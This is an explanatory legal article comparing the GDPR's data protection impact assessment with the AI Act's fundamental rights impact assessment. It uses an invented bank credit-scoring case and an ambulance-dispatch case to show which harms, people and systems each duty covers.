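# Rights and freedoms versus fundamental rights: what must be assessed under GDPR Article 35 and AI Act Article 27

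## The two duties and what each law says

Two EU laws require organisations to assess, before they start using a system, how it may harm people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) governs what organisations may do with personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Its Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for uses of personal data that are likely to create a high risk. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to AI systems for sensitive purposes such as policing, hiring and lending. Its Article 27 requires some of the organisations that use those systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

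A DPIA assesses risks to "rights and freedoms", and a FRIA assesses the impact on "fundamental rights". The two phrases may differ in law, though they are close to synonyms in everyday speech. An organisation that falls under both articles needs to know whether its DPIA already covers what a FRIA requires or leaves out people or harms that belong in one. The answer depends heavily on the wording of the two articles, which differ in whom they bind, what triggers the duty and what the finished document must contain.

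### Article 35 of the GDPR

The duty falls on the controller, the GDPR's name for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers practically anything done with data, from collection to deletion. Under paragraph 1, a controller must carry out a DPIA before it begins any type of processing likely to pose a high risk to the "rights and freedoms" of natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies. The controller must judge the risk from the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and new technology counts as a warning sign. The duty applies whether or not the processing involves AI, so a hospital that moves all its patient records into one new database may well need a DPIA. A single DPIA may cover several similar operations with similar high risks, and a controller that has a data protection officer must seek that officer's advice.

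Paragraph 3 gives a non-exhaustive list of three cases that always require a DPIA. The first is when a controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means, including profiling, and uses the result to make decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. The second is large-scale processing of especially sensitive data (for example, on health, ethnic origin or religion) or of data on criminal convictions. The third is systematic, large-scale monitoring of places open to the public.

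Lending falls under the clause on automated evaluation. Recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person. The clause still applies if a loan officer signs each refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", but Article 35 does not contain the word "solely". *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu's chart for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, pairs Article 22 with the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

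Paragraph 7 sets the minimum contents of a DPIA:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate in relation to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects, the people whose data the controller processes;
- the measures the controller plans in order to address those risks, such as safeguards and security measures, and to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR.

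Assessing necessity and proportionality is separate from assessing risk. A lender that wanted to read applicants' social media posts would have to explain why income and repayment history are not enough, even if it could show that the posts were perfectly secure.

Article 35 of the GDPR uses different wording for what triggers a DPIA and what the DPIA must assess. Under paragraph 1, a risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons triggers the duty, but the controller must then assess the impact "on the protection of personal data", which sounds much narrower. Paragraph 7 returns to rights and freedoms, but only those of data subjects. Lawyers who disagree about how broad a DPIA has to be can therefore each cite a phrase in Article 35 to support their reading.

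### Article 27 of the AI Act

The AI Act is less ambiguous about which rights it protects, since its Article 1 refers to the fundamental rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. The Charter, which the EU institutions proclaimed in 2000, lists rights including human dignity, private life, data protection, non-discrimination and a fair trial. It has had the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in December 2009. It binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. The AI Act names only some of these rights; Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, count 23 and link them to the matching provisions of the Charter.

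When a FRIA is required, the deployer must carry it out, not the provider. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, while the provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Most deployers don't have to carry out a FRIA, because Article 27 narrows the duty in several steps (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*).

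Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2) of the Act, meaning that their intended use is listed in Annex III. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. AI in products such as medical devices can also be classified as high-risk through product-safety law, but that classification does not trigger a FRIA.

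Which Annex III systems require a FRIA largely depends on who the deployer is. Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for systems in every area except critical infrastructure. Recital 96 of the AI Act mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as fields where such private entities work. Other private deployers must carry out a FRIA only for systems used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score (point 5(b) of Annex III), or for risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance (point 5(c)).

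The exception for critical infrastructure covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A city-owned waterworks that uses AI as a safety component in its pumping stations therefore does not have to carry out a FRIA for that system, even though the waterworks is a public body and the system is high-risk.

A deployer that does fall under Article 27 must set out six things, which paragraph 1 letters as follows:

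- (a) the deployer's own processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period of time over which it intends to use the system, and how often;
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to feel the effects in the specific context;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply with the system;
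- (e) how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, according to the instructions for use;
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Unlike the required contents of a DPIA, none of the six items in this list explicitly calls for a test of necessity and proportionality. A DPIA must also contain measures to address the risks, whereas item (f) covers the response once harm has occurred. A deployer could read (f) as a plan for handling complaints, though it would be odd for an FRIA to identify a risk under (d) and propose nothing to prevent it.

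The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider, but it must update the information when it considers that any of the six elements has changed. It must also notify a national authority of the results. Since a 2026 amendment, it may refer to or copy from its DPIA where the two assessments overlap.

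### Private employers and hiring software

A private company that uses AI in hiring does not have to carry out a FRIA unless it provides public services, though it is a common error to think that every such employer must. The *FRIA Guide* from Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, makes this error when it says that an organisation that scores CVs and ranks candidates with AI must carry one out because deployers of high-risk systems "in employment and similar domains" have that duty.

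Hiring software is high-risk, but ordinary private deployers will not owe a FRIA for using it. Article 27 covers them only for points 5(b) and 5(c) of Annex III, and recruitment is in point 4. This is easy to miss because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring side by side as examples of the high-risk class. A town council that sorts CVs with an AI tool will owe a FRIA, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool will not. The Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, accordingly refers to "certain deployers" throughout.

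The supermarket chain still has the general duties of any deployer of a high-risk system. It will very probably also have to carry out a DPIA, because ranking job applicants is an automated evaluation that feeds into important decisions about them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), published by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, correctly describes which deployers the Article 27 duty covers and criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

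### Two meanings of "high risk"

The two laws use "high risk" differently. Under the GDPR, the controller assesses whether its own planned processing is likely to pose a high risk, given the particular data, scale and purpose. Two companies with the same software can properly reach different conclusions. The AI Act classifies a system as high risk according to the purpose its provider intends for it. The deployer looks up whether its use is listed as high risk instead of assessing the danger itself.

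Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification is meant to be mechanical. The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and only a formal amendment can change it. A system's intended purpose determines its class, and the provider must classify it before it goes on the market. Human involvement does not by itself change the class. The only exception is in Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption, and scoring someone's creditworthiness from their personal data is profiling.

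Fazlioglu attributes the difference to the kind of law each one is. The AI Act is a product-safety regulation that also aims to protect individual rights, while the GDPR directly establishes rights over personal data. Product-safety law sorts goods into classes because manufacturers need to know which rules apply before they sell anything. A law that governs the conduct of controllers can allow each case to be assessed individually.

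An activity can be high-risk under one law but not the other. Large-scale camera surveillance of a shopping street is high-risk processing under the GDPR even if the cameras contain no AI. A small lender that scores thirty applicants a year might argue that its evaluation is not "extensive" enough for a compulsory DPIA, but its scoring system is in the AI Act's high-risk class regardless of how many applicants it scores.

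The list also draws fine distinctions within lending. On the Commission's reading, point 5(b) covers scoring for consumer credit and mortgages but not for leisure or travel loans, premium credit cards or margin trading, because those are not essential services. It also excludes scoring companies for business loans, systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, and systems that only set prices. A system that the provider intends for both essential and non-essential loans counts as high-risk. A bank that scored people only for holiday loans would therefore not have to carry out a FRIA, but its duty to carry out a DPIA would hardly change, because the applicants, the data and the refusals would be much the same.

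That reading is open to challenge. Point 5(b) makes an exception only for fraud, and the Commission takes the limit to essential services from the heading of point 5 and from recital 58. The guidelines are also still a draft. The European Commission's draft chapter on general principles (2026) acknowledges that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

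### When each duty applies

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, so controllers must already carry out DPIAs, including for AI. The FRIA duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, the date that CECU and Secure Privacy both give, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to 2 December 2027 along with most other rules for Annex III systems. The legislators postponed these rules because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and had by then published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI systems.

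Older systems have a further delay, which may matter more than the new date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. On this wording, a private bank that installs a scoring system in 2029 would seem not to need a FRIA for it if the provider had sold the same unchanged model since 2026. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

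### An invented example: the bank

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. A bank buys an AI system from a software company and uses it to score 40,000 people a year who apply for consumer loans and mortgages. The model first came on the market after 2 December 2027, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. Each year the bank wrongly refuses 400 applicants, people who would in fact have repaid. The errors do not fall evenly:

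| Applicants | Number per year | Wrongly refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent migrants | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 38,000 | 300 | 0.8% |
| Total | 40,000 | 400 | 1% |

Recent migrants are 5% of applicants but receive 25% of the wrong refusals. They are more than six times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly refused, which the overall rate of 1% does not show.

The bank is a controller under the GDPR, because it decides why and how to process the applicants' data, and a deployer under the AI Act. The software company is the provider. The 40,000 applicants are data subjects and also affected persons, a wider group that includes anyone the system's use affects. If a couple loses a house because the bank refused the mortgage, their children are affected persons even if the bank holds no data about them. The bank must carry out a DPIA, because it evaluates people extensively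 by automated means and bases loan decisions on the result, and a FRIA, because credit scoring is in point 5(b). It must complete both before it scores its first applicant, so the figures in the table would be forecasts from the provider's tests or from a trial run on past applications.

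## The view that the GDPR covers more

Read literally, "rights and freedoms" is wider than "fundamental rights". People have many rights that are not fundamental, such as the right to return shoes bought online within fourteen days. If a DPIA must cover those rights too, a bank that has done its DPIA properly has considered every type of harm that a FRIA would cover, and some that it would not. This argument concerns only types of harm, and the comparison comes out differently when the question is whose harm counts.

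Pandit and Rintamäki (2025) state this view most directly in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, which compares the two duties clause by clause to find out how much of a DPIA a deployer could reuse in a FRIA. They read "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR as all-encompassing, so that it includes the fundamental rights of EU law and also more specific rights, such as those the GDPR itself grants. They therefore consider a DPIA broader in scope than a FRIA, which concerns only fundamental rights. They base this on the wording and cite no court ruling for it.

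### The word missing from Article 35

Article 1(2) of the GDPR protects the "fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons". Article 6(1)(f) allows a controller to process data for its own legitimate interests unless the "interests or fundamental rights and freedoms" of the data subject outweigh them. Article 35 omits the word "fundamental" and refers to risks to "rights and freedoms", as do Article 24, on the controller's general responsibility, and Articles 33 and 34, on data breaches. Lawyers usually presume that a legislature which uses two expressions in one law means two different things. On that presumption, the drafters chose not to use the narrower term when they wrote about risk.

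The GDPR also uses "rights and freedoms" to cover at least one right that comes from ordinary legislation. Under Article 15(4), a person's request for a copy of their data must not harm the "rights and freedoms of others". Recital 63 gives the example of trade secrets, which the Charter does not mention.

The main support for this view is Recital 75, under which a risk to rights and freedoms may result from processing that could lead to "physical, material or non-material damage". The examples include discrimination, identity theft, fraud, financial loss, damage to reputation and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". The recital separately lists cases in which people might be deprived of their rights and freedoms, which suggests that harms such as financial loss count even when no one loses a right.

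Recital 91 is even more relevant to the bank. It describes processing as likely to pose a high risk in particular when it prevents people from "exercising a right or using a service or a contract". A loan is a contract, and the recital lists losing access to a contract alongside losing a right. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, already required checks on processing that posed specific risks to "rights and freedoms", and its recital 53 gave exclusion from "a right, benefit or a contract" as an example. The Charter did not exist in 1995, so "rights and freedoms" cannot originally have referred to it.

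At least one regulator uses the phrase "rights and freedoms" in this wide sense. *New notification of a personal data breach*, the page where organisations report breaches to the Swedish data protection authority (IMY), gives financial loss and reputational damage as examples of a risk to rights and freedoms. The page concerns Article 33 rather than Article 35, but both articles use the phrase.

### How the AI Act ties its term to the Charter

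The AI Act gives much less support for including rights outside the Charter. Article 1 refers to a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter. Recital 48 lists the rights that matter most when legislators decide whether a type of system is high-risk, including privacy, non-discrimination, education and consumer protection. It describes them as rights that the Charter protects and includes none that appear only in an ordinary directive.

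Article 1 of the AI Act lists health and safety separately from fundamental rights. So does Article 6(3), whose exemption depends on the risk to "the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people. The opening words of Article 27 require an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights but mention neither health nor safety. A strict reader could conclude that a FRIA need not deal with physical injury. Recital 75 of the GDPR lists physical damage first among the types of damage, so on this reading a DPIA would cover bodily harm and a FRIA would not.

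### Sorting the bank's harms

Some of the harms that the bank's scoring system could do infringe rights in the Charter. The bank wrongly refuses 5% of recent migrants but only 0.8% of other applicants. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on any ground and gives ethnic origin as an example. Recent migration is not one of the examples, but a gap this large could well amount to indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. If the bank wrongly refused recent migrants at the same rate as other applicants, it would wrongly refuse about 16 of them a year instead of 100, so the disparity accounts for about 84 of the 400 wrong refusals. Article 8 of the Charter protects personal data and includes a right to have errors corrected, which an applicant can rely on if they get a low score because the bank's records contain a namesake's unpaid debt.

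Other harms infringe rights that only ordinary legislation grants. One example is the right to human intervention in Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Consumers have this right when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The automated processing need only be part of the assessment, so the right applies even if a loan officer made the decision. The directive excludes mortgages, so a mortgage applicant has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions.

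The Charter does not give people a right to human review of a refused loan. If a bank answers a customer's complaint only by repeating the score, it has broken a legal duty to the customer, but perhaps not one that protects a fundamental right.

The disparity does not explain the remaining 316 or so wrong refusals. Let us suppose that in most of them the data were correct and the model was simply mistaken. These applicants would have repaid, but they may now borrow at a higher rate elsewhere or lose the flat they wanted to buy. EU law gives nobody a right to a loan, however creditworthy they are, so these applicants have lost an interest and not a right. Their loss is still an economic disadvantage of the kind that recital 75 describes.

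| Harm | Legal protection | "Rights and freedoms", read widely | "Fundamental rights", read strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank wrongly refuses migrants six times as often | Charter, Article 21 | Covered | Covered |
| The bank scores an applicant on a namesake's debt | Charter, Article 8, and the GDPR | Covered | Covered |
| The bank denies a consumer a human review | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Covered | Doubtful |
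| The bank refuses a loan that the applicant would have repaid, on correct data | No right to a loan | Covered, through recital 75 | Not covered by itself |

The readings differ only on the last two rows of the table. The right to human review is a right, so the absence of the word "fundamental" from Article 35 would be enough to include it. The argument for including the refused loan also has to rely on recitals 75 and 91, because applicants have no right to a loan.

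### Doubts from the GDPR's own wording

The omission of "fundamental" before "rights and freedoms" in GDPR Article 35 may mean less than it seems to. Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong?*, point out that the GDPR does not define the risk to rights and freedoms or leave the definition to national law. They infer from the case law of the Court of Justice that the phrase must have a single meaning throughout the EU, which courts have to derive from its context and the purpose of the GDPR. Article 1(2) states that purpose and refers to fundamental rights. They therefore read the phrase as covering "all fundamental rights", both in the Charter and in the laws of the member states, as long as the national rights do not undermine EU law.

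Their reading still makes the GDPR's phrase slightly wider than the AI Act's, since some national constitutions protect more than the Charter does. The German constitution, for instance, protects a general freedom of action, which German courts interpret very broadly. But national constitutions would not add the right to have a human review a loan refusal.

The drafters also did not consistently distinguish "rights and freedoms" from "fundamental rights and freedoms". Recital 51 says that processing sensitive data could create significant risks to "fundamental rights and freedoms", which looks like the same risk that Article 35 describes without the word "fundamental". The 1995 directive likewise used the word in its first article but not in its article on prior checks. The shorter phrase may be an abbreviation that successive drafters copied. A careful advocate might therefore not rest the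 case on the missing word alone. The example of trade secrets adds only a little, because that clause protects other people against a data subject's request and does not concern risk assessment.

The presumption that different words have different meanings also makes it harder to argue that Article 35 covers the refused loan. Article 6(1)(f) refers to "interests" as well as "fundamental rights and freedoms", and Article 22(3) requires safeguards for a person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". The drafters therefore named interests when they wanted to protect them. Article 35(7)(c), which requires the controller to assess risks, refers only to "rights and freedoms". Anyone who argues that Article 35 covers the right to human review because it omits "fundamental" has to explain why omitting "interests" does not exclude the harm to an applicant who would have repaid the loan.

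When the controller plans its safeguards, Article 35(7)(d) requires it to consider the "rights and legitimate interests" of data subjects and of anyone else the processing concerns. The bank can hardly take its applicants' interests into account if it has never considered how a refusal affects them.

### What recital 75 adds

Recital 75 can be read in two ways. On the wide reading, financial loss is itself a risk to rights and freedoms. On the other, the law protects the right, and financial loss is a possible consequence of a controller interfering with it. Kloza and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They describe discrimination, fraud and loss as possible consequences for people whose fundamental rights the processing affects. They add that a risk to a right can exist without any harm or damage, which would make little sense if the damage were itself the risk. The recital alone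 cannot settle which reading is correct, since recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but are not binding.

In practice, the second reading excludes less than one might expect. The bank's scoring always involves personal data, so it always touches the right to data protection in Article 8 of the Charter. Any result of the scoring, including a lost flat, can then count as a consequence of affecting that right. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about privacy in *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003), which concerned an Austrian law under which a public report would name public bodies' higher-paid employees and give their salaries. Kloza and colleagues relate that one harm the Court considered was that the publicity might damage the employees' chances of finding work elsewhere. The Court counted this harm when it judged how serious the interference with private life was, even though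 nobody has a right to be hired by a particular employer.

The Court's more recent *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), on the scores that a German credit agency sells to lenders, also supports this view but does not settle the matter. The Court described the risks of automated decisions as likely to weigh on the "legitimate interests and rights" of the data subject, which helps the refused borrower. But it was interpreting Article 22, which contains the word "interests", and did not have to decide what Article 35 means without that word.

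### The Working Party's gloss

Until 2018, the EU's national data protection authorities issued joint guidance through the Article 29 Working Party. Its 2014 statement on risk in data protection law explained the phrase "rights and freedoms", and its 2017 *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* repeated the explanation with small changes. According to the guidelines, the phrase mainly concerns privacy and data protection but can also involve "other fundamental rights". The examples are the right to liberty, the prohibition of discrimination, and freedom of speech, thought, movement, conscience and religion, all of which are in the Charter. Neither the right to human review of a loan decision nor an interest in getting the loan would seem to fit that list.

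Lawrence-Archer (2023), in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, used this Working Party passage to support a much more modest claim, calling it "well arguable" that a DPIA must cover fundamental rights beyond privacy. The legal opinion, written while the AI Act was still being negotiated, addressed the argument that a FRIA would only duplicate the DPIA. Lawrence-Archer found, however, that regulators' practical guidance mostly dealt with data security and confidentiality. The question in 2023 was therefore whether the GDPR's phrase "rights and freedoms" covered even the Charter rights in practice. The view that it covers more would require controllers to do much more than many of them were then doing.

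The gloss is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. It doesn't bind courts, and the words "such as" before the examples leave the list open. The 2014 statement also rejected an approach that looks only at damage, and called for controllers to consider every possible adverse effect, up to a general loss of social trust. The 2017 guidelines list processing that decides whether people can use a service or enter a contract among the signs that a controller probably needs a DPIA. Their example is a bank that checks customers against a credit reference database before offering them a loan. It is hard to believe that the resulting DPIA was meant to ignore the refusals.

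The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), has not made its position any clearer. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) went out for public consultation in March 2026. Its explainer tells controllers to identify threats to "rights and freedoms" that may cause physical, material or non-material damage, and refers them to recital 75 for the possible impacts. Two paragraphs later, on proportionality, the explainer uses the phrase "fundamental rights and freedoms". Nothing in the explainer suggests that the board intended a difference.

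### How much the Charter already covers

The view also depends on the mistaken premise that "fundamental rights" is a fairly short list. In *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) find that the Charter rights in recital 48 of the AI Act include workers' rights, consumer protection, intellectual property, good administration and environmental protection. They also argue that the recital is incomplete. For example, it does not mention freedom of religion, which is the basis for the Act's ban on certain systems that infer people's religious beliefs from biometric data. Their preliminary research suggests that the Act may affect the rights in all 50 substantive articles of the Charter.

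This mostly answers the point about physical injury. The Charter protects life in Article 2 and the integrity of the person in Article 3, so a FRIA on a system that could injure people would normally have to cover the injury under one of those articles. Lewis and colleagues list the relation between these two rights and the Act's separate protection of health and safety as an open question, and they mention the FRIA specifically. A minor injury might not come under either right. But a deployer would be taking a risk by leaving bodily harm out of a FRIA just because Article 27 does not contain the word "health".

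The Charter helps the bank's applicants less than its breadth suggests. Article 38 requires EU policies to ensure a high level of consumer protection, but it is addressed to policymakers and gives a borrower no claim against a bank. Article 41, on good administration, concerns the EU's own institutions and bodies. Article 17 protects property, but the Court of Justice held in *Sky Österreich* (2013) that it covers established legal positions and not mere commercial opportunities. A loan that the bank has not yet granted is at most an opportunity. Article 38 might provide some support for the consumer's right to human review, since the EU adopted the directive to protect consumers. An applicant whom the model misjudged has no obvious article to rely on, except indirectly through data protection.

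### "Risks of harm" in Article 27

The AI Act can also be read to cover ordinary harms. Article 27 begins with the impact on fundamental rights, but point (d) of paragraph 1 requires the deployer to set out the "specific risks of harm" to the people and groups affected, without adding "to their fundamental rights". Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and again does not limit harm to the loss of a right. According to recital 5, the harm that AI causes may be "physical, psychological, societal or economic", which is close to the list in recital 75 of the GDPR.

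There are two objections to reading point (d) this broadly. First, the deployer lists the risks of harm as part of an assessment whose stated subject is fundamental rights, so "risks of harm" can be read as risks of harm to those rights. Second, recital 5 concerns harm "to public interests and fundamental rights", which makes economic harm one form that an injury to a right can take. Recital 75 of the GDPR contains the same ambiguity, and it would be odd to resolve it broadly for one law and narrowly for the other.

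Pandit and Rintamäki read the FRIA more broadly than their conclusion about its scope suggests. In their reading, the effects on people that a deployer must look for include denial, detriment, fraud and loss, and they give denial of a service as an example. The deployer decides only afterwards whether an effect counts as an impact on fundamental rights. A bank that followed their method would list the refused loans at the start of its FRIA and might remove some of them at the end.

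There is a good reason to include wrongful refusals of credit in the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under Recital 58 of the AI Act, credit scoring is high-risk because it determines people's access to financial resources and to essential services such as housing, and because it may lead to discrimination. If access to money is part of the reason the bank must carry out a FRIA, an assessment that covered only discrimination would leave out part of what it is meant to address.

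### What courts and commentators have decided

In a survey that reflects the law as of July 2024, Kloza and colleagues counted 181 Court of Justice judgments on data protection, 90 of which mention risk. None of the rulings they discuss settles whether the "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 include rights from ordinary legislation or interests that are not rights. They draw examples from the cases, such as the stigma that may follow when a state publishes drivers' penalty points.

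Pandit and Rintamäki's reading has less support among commentators than the narrower one. Kloza and colleagues take "rights and freedoms" to mean only fundamental rights, and use a broader term, "negative consequences", for everything that could go wrong with personal data. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, describes the GDPR's approach to risk as centred on fundamental rights and considers the AI Act as a whole to be the broader of the two laws. However, none of these writers sets out to compare "rights and freedoms" with "fundamental rights" word by word, so their agreement carries less weight than it would if they had debated the difference.

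The courts may not address the question soon. Lawrence-Archer noted in 2023 that disputes about a DPIA's contents were rare compared with disputes about whether the controller had carried one out. There are exceptions, such as the Belgian data protection authority's 2022 fines against two airports over the poor quality of their DPIAs. But a regulator that finds no DPIA, or one that hardly describes the risks, can fine the controller without deciding how far "rights and freedoms" extend.

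## The view that the AI Act covers more

Some lawyers and human rights bodies consider the AI Act the wider law. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, argues that a FRIA covers all fundamental rights, whereas DPIAs in practice barely address any right except data protection. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) told the European Commission in its paper *10 key recommendations for Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that a DPIA can usefully complement a FRIA but cannot replace it, because the two differ in nature and purpose. ENNHRI's nearly 50 members are independent public bodies, and at least 15 of them have powers under Article 77 of the AI Act to obtain documents about AI systems.

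ENNHRI relied partly on Article 27(4), which then provided that a FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. The 2026 amendment replaced those words with a rule that lets a deployer refer to its DPIA or copy from it. The argument now has to rest on the differences between the two assessments.

### Systems that use no personal data

The GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data. The duty in Article 27 of the AI Act depends on what the system is for and who deploys it, so it can apply even when no personal data is processed.

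Suppose a city's ambulance service uses AI to rank districts every hour and sends its available ambulances to the highest-ranked ones first. The system uses only traffic reports and the number of past calls from each district, and the districts are too large for the call counts to identify anyone. In one district, many residents speak little of the national language and hesitate to call, so the system underestimates how much help they need. Their average wait for an ambulance rises from 9 minutes to 14.

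Anonymous statistics are not personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to the ranking and the service does not have to carry out a DPIA. But it very probably has to carry out a FRIA, because it is a public body and point 5(d) of Annex III lists systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services. The delay could affect the residents' rights to life, health care and non-discrimination, all of which are in the Charter.

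Turning individual call records into totals did involve processing personal data. But a DPIA on that step, if the law required one at all, would mainly concern how the records were handled. It would be unlikely to cover how long people wait for an ambulance, particularly if a separate statistics office had prepared the totals.

Cases where the AI Act requires an assessment but no personal data is processed are probably rare. Most entries in Annex III describe systems that evaluate individuals, such as loan applicants, pupils, job candidates or people who claim benefits, and an organisation can hardly evaluate someone without processing their data. Most of the policing entries also concern individuals. Software that only predicts which streets will have burglaries, one of the best-known uses of area-level data, would therefore seem to fall outside the annex, and a police force that used it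 on anonymous data would not have to carry out a FRIA or a data protection assessment.

### Data subjects and affected persons

Even when a system uses personal data, it can harm people whose data it does not use. Article 35(7)(c) of the GDPR mentions only risks to "data subjects", whereas a FRIA must consider all the people and groups the system is likely to affect.

The bank's scoring system could affect many people besides the 40,000 applicants. Suppose it lowers an applicant's score if many borrowers in the same postcode have defaulted. Over time, mortgages there become hard to get and homes hard to sell. A homeowner who has never applied to the bank loses money, although the bank has no data about them. Like the children of the couple who lost their house, the homeowner is an affected person but not a data subject.

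The usual answer is that the duty in Article 35(1) depends on a risk to "natural persons", which includes the homeowner and the children. Rehak, Kühne and Bock (2025), in *Analysis and constructive criticism of the official data protection impact assessment*, accordingly describe a DPIA as mainly identifying risks to the fundamental rights and freedoms of natural persons. Article 35(7)(d), on safeguards, also mentions "other persons concerned". If a risk to the children can help trigger a DPIA, it would be strange to leave that risk out of the assessment.

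This answer is persuasive about people, but it does not apply to the ambulance service, because the risk to natural persons must still come from processing personal data, and the ranking involves none.

ENNHRI also takes the word "groups" in Article 27 as a sign that a FRIA should consider collective harm. It recommends that the Commission's template also cover harm to society, including to democracy and the environment. Its example is a social media algorithm that polarises voters by promoting extreme opinions, even though no single user can point to an injury.

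The example fits ENNHRI's case poorly because a private company that runs a social network would not ordinarily have to carry out a FRIA. ENNHRI also acknowledges that the wording of Article 27 focuses on collective harm, and it has to rely on the recitals to include harm to society as a whole.

In the bank's case, a migrant who is wrongly refused sees only one refusal. The sixfold disparity becomes visible only when someone compares migrants with other applicants, and the AI Act directs the bank to that comparison by requiring it to consider groups. A competent DPIA would need the same comparison, because recital 75 of the GDPR lists discrimination as a harm, but a controller that considers one data subject at a time could easily miss the disparity.

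### What DPIAs cover in practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has twice interviewed people who develop and use AI about how they assess it. For its 2020 report *Getting the Future Right*, FRA spoke to just over a hundred officials, company staff and outside experts who dealt with AI in social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. FRA found that the organisations mainly carried out technical and data protection assessments, which "rarely address potential impacts on other fundamental rights".

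FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes little improvement. It draws on 38 interviews, 26 with providers or deployers and 12 with experts, which FRA held between summer 2024 and early 2025. They covered AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way, though more of them were aware of discrimination than in 2020.

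Many of the people FRA interviewed overlooked the rights most relevant to their own field. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. A provider of software that identifies asylum seekers' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later indicated that the software's evidence might influence the asylum decision. A deployer of an AI system in the field of employment had tested it for gender and age bias, which raised awareness but led to no new measures.

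FRA relied on what people told it and did not review a sample of DPIAs. It warns that the interviews do not represent all providers and deployers, and none of the interviews concerned credit scoring.

Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) asked more directly about DPIAs and similar privacy assessments in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, interviewing 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries between February and April 2025. Of the 22 who explained how they identify risks, 11 relied on brainstorming, discussion or professional experience. Seven looked for privacy harms to data subjects, and five worked from the GDPR's principles or similar privacy goals. Someone who starts from privacy harms is unlikely to consider rights such as the right to a fair trial.

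Several participants understood the duty broadly. One said a DPIA should identify risks to people's "fundamental rights and freedoms", and another said it goes beyond the protection of personal data. But eleven of the 26 said data subjects rarely or never took part in DPIAs, although Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires controllers to seek their views where appropriate. One participant had never involved them because clients saw no reason to. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so they may well be more conscientious than the average controller.

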